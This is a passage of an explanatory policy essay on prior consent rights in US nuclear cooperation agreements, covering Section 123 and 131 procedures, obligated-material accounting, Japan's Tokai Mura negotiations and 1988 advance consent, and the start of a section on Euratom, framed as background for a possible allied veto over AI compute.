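# Prior consent in nuclear cooperation agreements, and whether allies could hold a similar veto over AI compute

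## How a nuclear consent right works

A prior consent right is one state's right to approve or refuse a specified act by another state in advance. Such rights are routine in civilian nuclear trade. When the United States supplies reactor fuel or a reactor, American law requires the buyer to promise to ask permission before reprocessing the fuel or passing it to a third country. The state that grants or refuses permission is the holder of the right, and the state that must ask is the bound party. The holder is usually the bigger power. But Australia and Canada, which sell uranium, hold the same kind of right over much larger customers, and the United States itself must ask permission for some material and technology. These arrangements bear on whether allied governments could hold a comparable veto over American AI compute, the advanced chips and data centres that companies use to train and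 run AI models.

The American version of the promise is part of a Section 123 agreement, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. US law requires one before any significant civilian nuclear export. In *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for members of Congress, Kerr and Nikitin (2026) count more than 20 agreements with individual partners, plus one with Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community, and one with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. An agreement permits trade but does not guarantee it, and each shipment still needs its own export licence or other authorisation.

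### The fuel cycle and the two classes of state

Uranium leaves the mill as a yellow powder called yellowcake. The Australian Department of Industry's *Australia's nuclear material export obligations* describes yellowcake as the product of the first processing step in the fuel cycle. A conversion plant turns the powder into uranium hexafluoride. An enrichment plant then raises the share of uranium-235 from about 0.7 per cent, the natural level, to the 3 to 5 per cent that most power reactors need, and a fabricator makes the enriched uranium into fuel. Inside the reactor, some of the uranium turns into plutonium. Reprocessing chemically separates that plutonium and the leftover uranium from the used fuel so that both can go into new fuel.

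Either step can also lead to a bomb. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it to weapons levels, so nuclear agreements class uranium above 20 per cent uranium-235 as highly enriched. Plutonium in used fuel is hard to steal or use because the fuel is so radioactive, but reprocessing removes that obstacle. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* warns that a country with the technology for nuclear energy has most of what it needs for weapons as well.

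The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, divides its members into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China). All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states, which accept IAEA inspection and accounting ("safeguards") on all their nuclear material. The treaty does not forbid them to enrich or reprocess under those safeguards. A non-nuclear-weapon state can therefore lawfully come quite close to a weapon, and a supplier that objects has to get a say in some other way, such as through consent rights.

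### What American law demands

Lawfare's *Civil Nuclear Cooperation Through 123 Agreements* traces the start of US nuclear exports to President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953, which reversed an earlier export ban, partly to counter Soviet influence. The United States signed its first Section 123 agreement, with Turkey, in 1955 and had 34 in force by 1967, two-thirds of them for research only. It had been India's leading nuclear supplier before India exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

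Congress tightened the terms four years later in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. According to Kerr and Nikitin, its main additions were a requirement that a non-nuclear-weapon state have comprehensive IAEA safeguards before entering an agreement, a congressional review of export licences, and a halt to exports if a country tested a nuclear device, broke its safeguards agreement or continued weapons-related work. The Act also created the procedure for granting particular consents, which the next part of this section describes. It set a goal for talks with other countries, recorded in the U.S. Code, that no one anywhere should enrich or reprocess except under effective international auspices and inspection.

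Section 123a, in the subchapter of the U.S. Code that opens with *Effect of international arrangements*, sets nine criteria for an agreement:

1. Safeguards stay on everything the United States supplies, and on plutonium or enriched uranium made with it, for as long as the recipient has it, even after the agreement ends.
2. A non-nuclear-weapon state keeps IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, as a condition of further supply.
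3. Nothing supplied, and no plutonium or enriched uranium made with it, goes into a nuclear explosive, into research on one, or to any other military purpose.
4. The United States may demand the return of what it supplied, and of what the recipient produced with it, if the recipient explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement. Nuclear-weapon states are exempt from this one.
5. Supplied material, supplied reactors and the material they produce "will not be transferred to unauthorized persons or beyond the jurisdiction or control" of the recipient without American consent.
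6. The recipient guards the material adequately.
7. The recipient will not reprocess or enrich the material without prior American approval. Nor may plutonium, highly enriched uranium or irradiated fuel be "otherwise altered in form or content without the prior approval of the United States".
8. The recipient stores separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium only where the United States has agreed in advance.
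9. If the recipient builds a plant with sensitive American technology, the plant and its products fall under all the same requirements.

The fifth, seventh and eighth are consent rights. The seventh covers material that came from the United States and any material that has been through a reactor supplied by the United States. So a country that fuels an American reactor with uranium from somewhere else still needs American approval to reprocess the used fuel. The phrase about form and content also covers work on used fuel that stops well short of separating plutonium.

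Before an agreement takes effect, the president sends it to the foreign affairs committees of both houses, with a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement in which the State Department explains how the text meets the criteria. A 30-day consultation period follows. Agreements that cover reactors above five thermal megawatts, or the fuel for them, then go before the whole Congress for 60 days. Both periods are counted in days of "continuous session", which include weekends but exclude long recesses, and the count restarts if Congress adjourns for the last time in its term. The agreement can then enter into force unless a joint resolution against it has become law.

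An agreement therefore takes effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. Such a resolution needs the president's signature, so opponents of an agreement that the president wants must in practice win two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Before 1985, Congress could block an agreement more easily, by a concurrent resolution, which doesn't need the president's signature, but the Supreme Court had cast doubt on that procedure in 1983. Congress must vote in favour of an agreement if the president exempts the partner from one of the nine criteria, on the ground that insisting on it would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or endanger national security. Kerr and Nikitin class every agreement now in force as non-exempt, although Congress passed separate legislation to allow the agreement with India.

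### One request, step by step

The agreement requires the partner country to ask for consent. The United States answers a particular request later, through a "subsequent arrangement" under Section 131 of the same Act.

Australia runs a research reactor, OPAL, at Lucas Heights in New South Wales. Australia holds consent rights over its own uranium customers, but OPAL's used fuel is subject to American conditions, so Australia needed American consent to send 186 used fuel assemblies to France. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2025), the assemblies held about 425 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and 4 kilograms of plutonium, and they were going to the French company Orano's La Hague plant for reprocessing. Both the retransfer to another jurisdiction and the reprocessing needed consent.

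Under the U.S. Code's *Subsequent arrangements*, the Secretary of Energy decides such requests but needs the Secretary of State's concurrence and must consult the Secretary of Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If any of the four thinks the arrangement might contribute significantly to proliferation, the State Department has 60 days to write an assessment statement, and the Energy Department must wait for it unless the president waives the deadline. The notice about the OPAL fuel doesn't mention such a statement.

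The next step is a written finding that the arrangement "will not be inimical to the common defense and security". The acting head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, signed the finding for the OPAL fuel on 30 April 2025. The notice appeared in the Federal Register on 8 May. No arrangement may take effect until 15 days after publication, which meant 23 May at the earliest. Because the request concerned reprocessing, the department also had to send its reasons to the two foreign affairs committees and let 15 days of continuous session pass. The two periods can run at the same time. Congress has no special vote at this stage, but a member who objects has about two weeks to put pressure on the department, or can try to pass a new law.

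Before approving reprocessing, the Secretaries of Energy and State must also both conclude that it, or a later transfer of more than 500 grams of the separated plutonium to a non-nuclear-weapon state, will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. The most important factor is whether the United States would get "timely warning" of any diversion, well before the other state could make the material into an explosive. The aim is for inspectors to raise the alarm while governments still have time to act.

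The test leaves much to the judgement of the people who apply it. Section 131 does not define "timely" in days or weeks, and it ranks warning time first among the factors without making it decisive. The test is also weaker for older plants. If a plant had already handled power-reactor fuel before 10 March 1978, or had already been the subject of an American approval, the Secretary of Energy need only "attempt to ensure" comparable conditions. The OPAL notice nonetheless includes the full judgement that the risk would not rise significantly. That case was easy anyway, because it involved only a few kilograms of plutonium going to a country that has had nuclear weapons since before the NPT.

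American conditions still applied once the fuel reached France. The notice cites the Section 123 agreements with both Australia and Euratom because the fuel was leaving the Australian agreement and coming under the Euratom one. Under an export rule in the 1978 Act, the United States can approve a retransfer only if the new recipient accepts the same conditions. Orano was to take ownership of the recovered plutonium, but only for use in fuel for civilian power stations in the European Union or for disposal on terms acceptable to the United States.

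Case-by-case approval is slow for a country that reprocesses as national policy, and it makes a plant worth billions depend on another government's current attitude. Section 131 offers some reassurance by committing the United States to consider requests in a timely way, and faster where the terms are already in an agreement that Congress has reviewed. It also disclaims any intention to prohibit the reprocessing of foreign-owned fuel permanently or unconditionally. Advance consent is a fuller remedy. The holder of the consent right gives it once for a stated programme or period, and Japan obtained it for 30 years.

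### How an obligation follows the material

A consent right depends on knowing which uranium is American, but nobody can tell by physical examination, because conversion and enrichment plants mix uranium from many mines and one atom of uranium-235 is the same as any other. *Safeguards on Australian Uranium Exports*, a 2000–01 account by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT), describes the route that a Japanese utility's purchase of Australian uranium might take, through conversion in Canada, enrichment in France, fabrication in Japan and reprocessing in the United Kingdom. Origin mostly does not matter to IAEA inspectors, whose job is to check that material stays in peaceful use whoever sold it, so suppliers need separate records to apply their own conditions.

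Governments keep those books by tracking obligated material, which carries conditions owed to a foreign supplier. Two conventions make this accounting possible. Under equivalence, when obligated uranium is mixed with other uranium and can no longer be identified, the operator designates an equal quantity of the same quality as obligated in its place. Natural uranium therefore cannot replace enriched uranium. Under proportionality, the obligated fraction of a process's output equals the obligated fraction of its input. This also applies in a reactor, so the obligation passes from the uranium to the plutonium made from it.

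Some Australians have objected that under these rules nobody can tell whether Australian atoms end up in weapons. DFAT accepts that atoms can't be traced individually, and says the aim is for Australian supply to add nothing to the quantity or quality of any military material. That is a reasonable standard for a substance of this kind, but it is applied through bookkeeping, which is only as reliable as the records of the countries that hold the material. It also leaves open whether a customer with weapons could burn Australian uranium in its power stations and save its own for the military. DFAT noted at the time that the nuclear-weapon states eligible to buy had stopped making fissile material for weapons, which answers the concern as long as it remains true.

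A single batch of nuclear material can be subject to several suppliers' conditions. The United States and Canada attach their own obligations to material they upgrade, so Australian uranium enriched in the United States carries both Australian and American obligations and must satisfy both agreements.

Suppose a Japanese utility buys 40 tonnes of natural uranium from Australia and sends it to the United States for enrichment. The plant processes it with 60 tonnes from mines elsewhere. It makes 12 tonnes of reactor-grade uranium, at 4 per cent uranium-235, from the 100 tonnes, leaving 88 tonnes of depleted uranium.

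| Stage | Total | Australian-obligated | US-obligated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium into the plant | 100 t | 40 t | none assumed |
| Enriched uranium out | 12 t | 4.8 t | 12 t |
| The utility's share, as fuel in Japan | 4.8 t | 4.8 t | 4.8 t |
| Plutonium in that fuel after use | about 43 kg | about 43 kg | about 43 kg |

Under the proportionality principle, 40 per cent of the 12 tonnes of product, or 4.8 tonnes, is Australian-obligated. Under the equivalence principle, any 4.8 tonnes can carry that label, so the plant can assign it to the batch it ships to the utility that paid for Australian uranium. All 12 tonnes also become US-obligated because they were enriched in the United States. Australia treats the shipment to Japan as a retransfer, so the American side needs Australian consent for it. Japan first confirms in writing that it will hold the fuel under its agreement with the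 United States.

The utility burns the fuel, producing plutonium. In the OPAL fuel, plutonium came to a little over 0.9 per cent of the uranium by weight. Power-reactor fuel differs, but if 0.9 per cent serves as a rough figure, the 4.8 tonnes yield about 43 kilograms of plutonium, more than 20 times the 2 kilograms at which the US–Japan agreement requires its highest level of physical protection. All of this plutonium carries both labels, so the utility needs consent from both Washington and Canberra to reprocess it, and either government can block it. To have this done in France, the utility also needs both governments' consent to the retransfer.

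In practice, both the United States and Australia have given Japan advance consent, so the utility has to stay within existing terms. A buyer can also change how many governments it must ask. If the utility had bought its enrichment in France, American consent rights would not have applied at that stage, although they would have applied once the fuel went into an American-supplied reactor. If it had bought no Australian uranium, Australia would have had no say. For a single batch, consent rights depend on who mined the uranium, who enriched it and who built the reactor, not on a country's size or alliances.

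### What the holder can do about a breach

A recipient that goes ahead without asking faces two main penalties. The first is the end of American nuclear exports. Section 129 of the Act, titled *Conduct resulting in termination of nuclear exports* in the U.S. Code, requires this when the president finds that a non-nuclear-weapon state has exploded a nuclear device, ended or materially violated its IAEA safeguards, or done work directly significant to making nuclear explosives without sufficient progress toward stopping. Kerr and Nikitin add grounds that apply to any country, including a material violation of its agreement with the United States. Reprocessing American fuel without approval could qualify. The president can waive the cut-off by finding that ending exports would seriously prejudice non-proliferation aims or endanger national security. The waiver stands unless Congress enacts a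 resolution against it within 60 days of session.

The other penalty is the return right in the fourth criterion. The statute requires this right only for a nuclear explosion or the end of safeguards, but an agreement can go further. The US-Japan *Agreement for Cooperation* (1987) on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy extends it to breaches of the articles on storage, retransfer or reprocessing. The injured side may then stop cooperating, terminate the agreement and require the return of what it supplied and of the plutonium or enriched uranium made with it. It must first consult, weigh the economic effects, and pay fair market value for whatever it takes back. The consent rights remain in force even if the agreement is terminated.

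A government is unlikely to ship a reactor that has run for 20 years, or several hundred tonnes of highly radioactive used fuel, back to the supplier, so the return right matters most for fresh fuel and separated plutonium. For everything else, the holder's leverage is its ability to withhold the next delivery. The strength of that leverage depends on how much the recipient still needs to buy and how many other sellers could supply it.

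### Consent rights, peaceful-use obligations and bans

A consent right differs from a peaceful-use obligation, though much discussion of nuclear agreements conflates the two. A consent right lets another government decide whether the recipient may take a particular action. Under a peaceful-use obligation, the recipient makes a standing promise not to use the material for weapons or, in some agreements, for any military purpose. The range of excluded uses depends on the drafting. The Australian Safeguards and Non-proliferation Office's *Australia's Uranium Export Policies* includes weapons, military reactors, naval propulsion, depleted-uranium munitions and the production of tritium for weapons among them. Such a promise does not let the supplier give or withhold permission case by case. If the recipient breaks it, the supplier can only complain and apply the penalties.

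The United Arab Emirates accepted an outright ban on enrichment and reprocessing in 2009, agreeing that it "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory" or otherwise carry out either activity there. The National Academies' *Nuclear Cooperation Agreement Details* (2023) describes these terms as no enrichment or reprocessing without American consent, but the treaty text that Kerr and Nikitin quote prohibits both unconditionally. American law does not require such a ban.

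The Emirati ban is also broader than a consent right, because it covers everything on Emirati territory, whatever its origin. A consent right applies only to obligated material. The Arms Control Association points out that a recipient whose agreement has only the standard terms can buy enrichment or reprocessing technology elsewhere and use it on uranium from other suppliers. The United States would have no right to block this.

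### Reciprocal wording

On paper, many of these agreements treat the parties alike. The US–Japan agreement allows either side's material to be reprocessed, or to leave the receiving country, "if the parties agree", which gives each government a veto without calling it one. The United States would therefore need Japan's consent to reprocess or re-export anything Japan ships to it under the agreement.

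Japan makes nearly all the requests for consent, however, because nearly all the material has gone from the United States to Japan. In American law, Section 123a lists guarantees that the other party must give but none that the United States must give. The US–Japan agreement is otherwise symmetrical, but it treats the two countries differently where the NPT distinguishes nuclear-weapon states from non-nuclear-weapon states. Safeguards cover all nuclear activities in Japan but only civil ones in the United States. The United States may demand its material back if Japan explodes any nuclear device, but Japan may do so only if the United States explodes a device that used material covered by the agreement.

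Reciprocal wording can still matter when the trade runs the other way. According to the Australian Safeguards and Non-proliferation Office's *Bilateral Safeguards*, Australia keeps an inventory of foreign-obligated material and reports on its movements, just as its customers report to Australia. The United States keeps similar accounts of its obligations to other countries. In the example above, the American enrichment plant was left with 88 tonnes of depleted uranium. By proportionality, about 35 tonnes are Australian-obligated, and the United States would need Australia's consent to transfer them to anyone else.

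## Japan: from single approvals to a 30-year consent

In 1977 Japan completed a pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai Mura, a village north-east of Tokyo. In the late 1960s American officials had urged Japan to build such a plant, according to the State Department's *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility*, a briefing paper of November 1980. But President Carter, who took office in January 1977, soon adopted a policy of discouraging reprocessing, which conflicted with Japan's plan to reprocess American fuel at the plant. The two governments took eleven years to reach a standing consent.

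### What Washington could refuse in 1977

Japan and the United States cooperated under an agreement of February 1968, made ten years before Congress wrote the nine criteria into Section 123a. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *新日米原子力協力協定* ("New Japan–US Nuclear Cooperation Agreement") reproduces the 1968 text in both languages. The United States promised to supply all the enriched uranium for a listed programme of Japanese power reactors, three of them already under construction. In return, Japan could not send the supplied material, or plutonium made from it, to any third country unless the US Atomic Energy Commission agreed.

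The clause on reprocessing inside Japan was narrower. It required only a "joint determination" by the two governments that safeguards could be "effectively applied" at the plant. The United States could decline to make that finding about inspection and accounting, but it had no general right under the agreement to object to reprocessing there.

American officials knew this. Smith, Holbrooke and Nye (1977), in *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility*, wrote that American rights at Tokai "relate exclusively to judging safeguards effectiveness". They also conceded that one option under study, which would have barred the plant from separating any pure plutonium, went "far beyond the intent" of the clause. They got round this by saying that the United States was not ready to make the safeguards finding for full-scale operation. It would make a finding for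 a limited amount of fuel and reserve judgement on the rest, so a yes-or-no decision about inspection became a limit on how much fuel the plant could reprocess.

### Japan's case and the settlement

Japan argued mainly from its energy needs. The State Department said Japan depended on Middle Eastern oil states for 75 per cent of its energy resources, and Japanese planners saw plutonium as fuel for a future generation of breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they burn. Prime Minister Fukuda publicly called the plant a life-and-death issue and raised it with Carter twice. According to *Japanese may ask U.S. for stable uranium flow*, an early 1977 press report in the Papers Past archive, he told a parliamentary committee that nobody need fear Japanese nuclear weapons and that peaceful use was a separate matter.

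Japanese negotiators also complained of discrimination, since Washington was not asking the same of Western Europe. And they worried that they could lose their warranties if they modified the plant without the French contractor's approval or never ran it as designed.

From 27 June to 11 July 1977, a joint team of experts examined fourteen ways of running the plant. Some would have produced a mixture of uranium and plutonium instead of pure plutonium ("coprocessing"), and others would have left the product too radioactive to handle easily. The team estimated that the options would cost between about $240 million and $2.2 billion, including delay and debt. Smith and colleagues thought the more plausible ones would cost between $15 million and $400 million, and that none offered a foolproof barrier to diversion. They recommended starting in the ordinary way with about 70 tonnes of fuel, then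 running a coprocessing experiment.

The officials also worried about precedent. If Tokai opened, the American nuclear industry could demand the same for Barnwell, a domestic reprocessing plant more than six times as large, and countries such as Brazil, Pakistan and India could ask for equal treatment. The officials prepared a list of reasons why Tokai was special: it was already built, it was only a pilot plant, and it belonged to an NPT member. South Korea later pressed for equal treatment anyway.

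Mike Mansfield, the new American ambassador in Tokyo, did the most to change President Carter's mind. The Japan Times' *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant* (2003) draws on declassified documents in which Mansfield warned Carter that stopping the plant would damage relations with Japan and pressed for a quick compromise. Carter agreed to let the plant operate but asked for commitments in exchange. His instructions, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Vance*, included asking Japan to state publicly that it was too early to recycle plutonium in ordinary light water reactors, and to support an international study of fuel cycles less easily used for weapons.

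At the end of August, Japan added its own offer to defer building the plant that would convert Tokai's plutonium into a form usable in fuel. Smith (1977), in *Significance of the Japanese Offer to Delay Construction*, called this a very important concession because no reactor could use the plutonium separated at Tokai without the conversion plant.

In September 1977 the two governments agreed that Japan could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel at Tokai over an initial two years, without modifying the plant. Tokai could handle 210 tonnes a year at full capacity, so the limit allowed less than six months of reprocessing at that rate. According to *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Japan would store the separated plutonium for those two years and not turn it into fuel. It also agreed to consult Washington before any major move towards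 a second, larger plant.

Each side got something it had no right to demand under the 1968 agreement. The United States obtained promises about recycling, conversion and a second plant, although its legal right covered only safeguards at the first. Japan got a plant that ran as designed, against the declared policy of the country that enriched its uranium and guaranteed its defence. Since the United States was both the stronger ally and the main supplier, this episode can't show which role gave it leverage. It does show how much a refusal can hurt the country that holds the veto. Carter had a strong bargaining position and cared about his policy, but a warning from his ambassador about the alliance was enough to make him compromise.

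### One shipment at a time

Tokai was too small for all of Japan's used fuel, so Japanese utilities looked to the British plant at Windscale (later renamed Sellafield) and the French one at La Hague. The United States had a broad right to block these retransfers, because the 1968 agreement let it refuse them without any finding about safeguards. It seldom did so before 1978. *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (Greenberg, 2019) quotes a 1979 law review article which found that officials granted such requests "almost as a matter of course", on a standard form.

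That changed with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 and its procedure for subsequent arrangements. Japan was the first country to go through it. In August 1978, as Kerr and Nikitin recount, the Energy Department notified Congress of a Japanese request to send used fuel to Britain. The fuel belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company. The congressional waiting period ended on 21 September, but the transfer did not go ahead then. In a transcript of House hearings published by the U.S. Congress, the chairman explains that he wrote to the president on 15 September with his concerns and that the administration deferred its final decision. The committee was already expecting a second case, in which another Japanese utility, Kansai, would send fuel to La Hague.

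The administration said at the same hearings that it would judge every request separately. The House committee that reported the 1978 bill had wanted stricter limits until governments upgraded existing plants. Until then, it thought the United States should approve reprocessing only for a compelling need, such as a utility running out of room to store used fuel.

This made long contracts hard for a Japanese utility to plan around. A utility knows years ahead when its reactors will discharge used fuel, and it must have somewhere to put that fuel. Under the new procedure, it could book space at a British or French plant without knowing whether the next load could leave Japan. One congressman's letter could delay a load that the administration favoured. Bringing the plutonium back to Japan required a separate approval, perhaps under a different president.

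Tokai ran into the same difficulty. The two governments extended the 1977 arrangement to April 1981 but kept the 99-tonne limit. By November 1980 the plant had reprocessed about 79 tonnes, and its operators planned to reprocess another 50 to 70 tonnes in a five-month run from mid-January, which would have reached the limit in late February or early March. State Department officials feared a shutdown in the middle of the run and a public row in Japan, and any new arrangement could take effect only after sitting before Congress.

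An interim deal in January 1981 averted this. According to the State Department's *Tokai-Mura Negotiations Text of Notes* (1981), Japan could reprocess 50 more tonnes if it made no move to establish a new reprocessing plant before 1 June. The United States thus allowed a few more months of operation at one plant in exchange for a few months of delay at another. A right to approve reprocessing case by case makes such bargains possible, and Japan had good reason to want an end to them.

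### The Reagan administration changes the policy

President Reagan announced in July 1981 that the United States would not "inhibit or set back" civil reprocessing in countries with advanced nuclear programmes where it posed no proliferation risk. Mansfield, still ambassador, called the American curbs a "thorn in the Japanese side" (National Security Archive, *US-Japan Negotiations Over Reprocessing, Plutonium Use*, 2019). Senator John Glenn, a principal sponsor of the 1978 Act, opposed any exception for Japan.

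On 30 October 1981 the two governments signed a new safeguards finding for Tokai, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Joint determination for reprocessing of special nuclear material of United States origin* (1981). It let the plant run at its full 210 tonnes a year. Japan agreed to convert the separated plutonium into a mixture with uranium, and said it intended to use the plutonium for research on breeder and other advanced reactors. The finding was to last until the governments had worked out arrangements on a "long-term, predictable and reliable basis", which they meant to do by the end of 1984 but did almost three years late.

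In June 1982 the State Department announced a new general policy of granting long-term approvals "for the life of specific, carefully defined programs", and by September it was offering such terms to Japan and Euratom. *Make US-Japanese Nuclear Cooperation Stable Again*, published by NPEC, a research group that opposes plutonium fuel, attributes the change to Reagan's wish not to treat one close ally worse than another, since Washington had already let the Euratom countries reprocess.

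Sweden, Norway and Finland were the first to receive 30-year consents, in agreements of 1984 and 1985. These limited consents let each country send used fuel to the British and French plants without asking again, but it still had to ask before any plutonium came back. Since Britain and France already had nuclear weapons, no country without nuclear weapons gained separated plutonium under the advance consent alone.

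### What the 30-year consent covered

The governments announced the outline of a new agreement with Japan in January 1987, signed it on 4 November and brought it into force on 17 July 1988. The main text keeps the consent right, in the reciprocal "if the parties agree" wording. A second document, the implementing agreement, then supplies that agreement in advance. GAO's *B-230201* (1988), a legal opinion by the auditing agency of Congress (then the General Accounting Office), lists what it allowed for the life of the agreement:

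- Japan could reprocess American-obligated fuel, or alter its form or content, at designated plants in Japan.
- It could store plutonium at designated sites in Japan.
- It could send used fuel to designated plants abroad, initially Sellafield and La Hague, and bring the plutonium back.
- It could transfer fresh natural and low-enriched uranium to designated countries, though not to make highly enriched uranium.
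- It could send small amounts of unirradiated plutonium-bearing material, up to 500 grams per shipment and per Japanese facility each year, to designated foreign facilities for irradiation, and take it back.

The consent covered plants in Japan, including Tokai, as well as plants not yet built, which Japan could add to the programme by notifying the United States. These included the larger plant that the two sides had argued about since 1977, which Japan later built at Rokkasho, in the far north of the main island.

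The Energy Department also gave 30-year approval for returning plutonium from Europe to Japan by sea. Kerr and Nikitin note that this required a subsequent arrangement, which went to Congress separately and took effect in October 1988. After that, individual shipments of plutonium from Sellafield or La Hague no longer needed separate American approval.

The United States could suspend all or part of its consent if it saw a serious rise in proliferation risk or a comparable threat to its own security. It could do so only in the most extreme circumstances and by a decision at the highest level of government. It had to weigh the economic effects and try to avoid disrupting Japan's fuel cycle, and the suspension could go no further and last no longer than the case required. The two parties also had to handle the case in a way acceptable to both, which gave Japan a say in how the United States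 used this power. Greenberg, a lawyer critical of the policy, considers the power unworkable in practice.

### Did the law allow it?

A majority of both foreign affairs committees thought the agreement did not meet the statutory criteria. In December 1987, 15 senators and 23 representatives wrote to the president asking him to renegotiate it or resubmit it as an exempted agreement, which both houses would have had to approve. The administration insisted that the agreement met the criteria and did neither.

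The critics started from Section 123a, which requires a guarantee that the other country will not reprocess "without the prior approval of the United States". Greenberg argues that an agreement containing both this guarantee and the approval does not really differ from one that simply permits reprocessing. He also points out that before 1978 the law barred retransfers "except as specified in the agreement", and that Congress struck those words out, apparently to stop agreements from giving the permission themselves. A House report from the time called for American consent rights to be "unqualified".

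The text of the statute supports the critics less than this history does. An approval given in 1988 for fuel reprocessed in 2010 is "prior" in the ordinary sense, and no provision requires approval batch by batch or in a particular document. GAO conceded both points, although it agreed with the critics about what Congress had probably expected. The guarantee also kept some force, because Japan still had to ask before sending used fuel to a plant in any country outside the list.

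Section 131 is a bigger problem for the administration. Its proliferation test compares the risk after an approval with "that which exists at the time that approval is requested". Greenberg reads this phrase as requiring a new assessment each time, though it could also just set the baseline for the comparison. Even on that reading, a secretary who approves a 30-year programme in 1987 has to judge what the risk will be in 2017, and whether there will be timely warning throughout.

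The two departments tried to make that judgement. They admitted that Japan already had enough material for a bomb and had, or could get, much of the technology needed for its components. But they argued that to build one, Japan would have to redirect key people and acquire special equipment that its industry didn't make, and that inspectors and intelligence agencies would notice. They added that the consent applied only where reprocessing continued to meet the criteria in American law.

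GAO rejected this and concluded that the agreement did not meet the requirements of either Section 123a or Section 131. It accepted that political and economic signs could count as evidence of a coming diversion, but thought they could not replace a technical estimate of how fast a country could turn plutonium into a weapon. GAO said nobody could give such an estimate for 30 years ahead "with any degree of confidence", since technology, inspection methods and relations with Japan might all change. It also said that a promise to keep meeting the criteria left the executive branch to review its own work.

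The objection is strongest for plants that had not yet been built. Tokai, which had American approval from 1977, probably qualified for the weaker test that Section 131 applies to older plants. An unbuilt plant had to meet the full test, but in 1987 officials did not know how big it would be, how it would work or how well inspectors could measure the plutonium inside it, so a finding of timely warning was close to a guess. The administration was right that one approval may cover a whole programme, but it approved a programme whose main part it could not yet assess.

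A middle course was available. GAO pointed out that Section 131 lets an agreement set the terms for future approvals, which then go through a faster version of the normal procedure. Japan would have known the conditions in advance, and Congress would still have received notice and its 15-day review period. Japan would have had most of the predictability it needed, but a later administration could still have refused an approval, which was the risk Japan most wanted to remove.

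Congress let the agreement stand. When the Senate debated it on 21 March 1988, senators had the GAO opinion, and both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Department opposed the agreement. A resolution of disapproval failed by 53 votes to 30. Three members of Congress and six public-interest groups had challenged the Scandinavian agreements in court in 1985, but a federal judge dismissed their suit as a political question without ruling on what the Act allowed. No court has settled that point, and Greenberg himself thinks a challenge would fail because Congress has acquiesced for so many years.

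### How much control was left

The agreement's first 30 years ended on 17 July 2018, but its terms keep it in force until one party terminates it. CNDP's *An Alternative to the Continued Accumulation of Separated Plutonium in Japan*, a critical analysis, puts Japan's plutonium stock at 48 tonnes at the end of 2017 and estimates that Japan would need more than a decade to turn most of it into reactor fuel. Including reprocessing, that fuel costs about ten times as much as ordinary enriched uranium.

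In a Carter-era memo, National Security Council staff predicted that the plutonium surplus from Japan's plans would "more than swamp" world demand by 2000, according to the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang*. In the 1977 talks, Smith and colleagues had wanted Japan to separate plutonium only as fast as its advanced reactors needed it. By Greenberg's account, the 1988 consent allowed Japan to use plutonium without restriction. Some of the 48 tonnes may have come from fuel with no American obligation on it, and Washington could not have blocked that part. But if American officials had still had to approve each reprocessing campaign and each shipment, they could have asked what the previous batch was for.

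Japan planned the Rokkasho plant to separate up to 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, which at full output would add another 48 tonnes in six years. At the time of the rollover, its opening was 24 years late, and it later missed its new target of 2021. Technical problems caused the delays. Washington had consented in 1988 and had no further decision to make on whether the plant should run.

The United States also kept other powers. Japan must still comply with the peaceful-use obligation and IAEA safeguards, and notify Washington of international transfers and of new plants in the programme. The United States can also demand material back after a serious breach. These powers help if Japan breaks its commitments, but they are of little use if it complies and still separates more plutonium than it can use as fuel.

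Since 2018 Washington has had a stronger option than suspension, because it can end the agreement without showing the extreme circumstances that suspension requires. If either government ended the agreement, the advance consent would lapse but the underlying consent rights would survive, so Japan would presumably have to seek case-by-case approval again for material it already holds. Japan therefore has little to gain from using its own right to terminate. If the United States terminated, it would give up the framework for its nuclear trade with Japan and start the sort of quarrel with an ally that Carter backed away from in 1977. Neither government had ended the agreement by September 2026, when Kerr and Nikitin still listed it as in force.

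## Euratom: a recipient strong enough to hold out

In the early 1980s a Japanese utility needed American permission for each load of American-enriched fuel it sent to La Hague for reprocessing. A German utility could send the same kind of fuel there without permission because West Germany belonged to Euratom, and Euratom's agreements with the United States gave Washington no say over reprocessing within Euratom.

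Euratom dates from 1957. Its tasks are to promote nuclear industry, secure the supply of fuel and inspect nuclear material with its own safeguards staff. By 1995 it had 15 member states, which the United States treated as a single party for nuclear trade. Moving fuel from Germany to France therefore did not count as a retransfer.

The United States signed agreements with Euratom in 1958 and 1960. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1995), they barred weapons and other military uses, required Euratom safeguards, and required Euratom to get American consent before sending American material outside the Community, but gave the United States no other consent rights. GAO's *Proposed U.S.-EURATOM Agreement* (1996) attributes the lack of other consent rights to the agreements predating the 1978 Act, though Japan's 1968 agreement also predated the Act and still required a joint finding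 on safeguards before Japan could reprocess. Euratom's own inspectors probably account for some of the difference, because the United States had already accepted their safeguards in the Euratom agreements and so had less reason to require a separate finding at each plant.

### Yearly waivers

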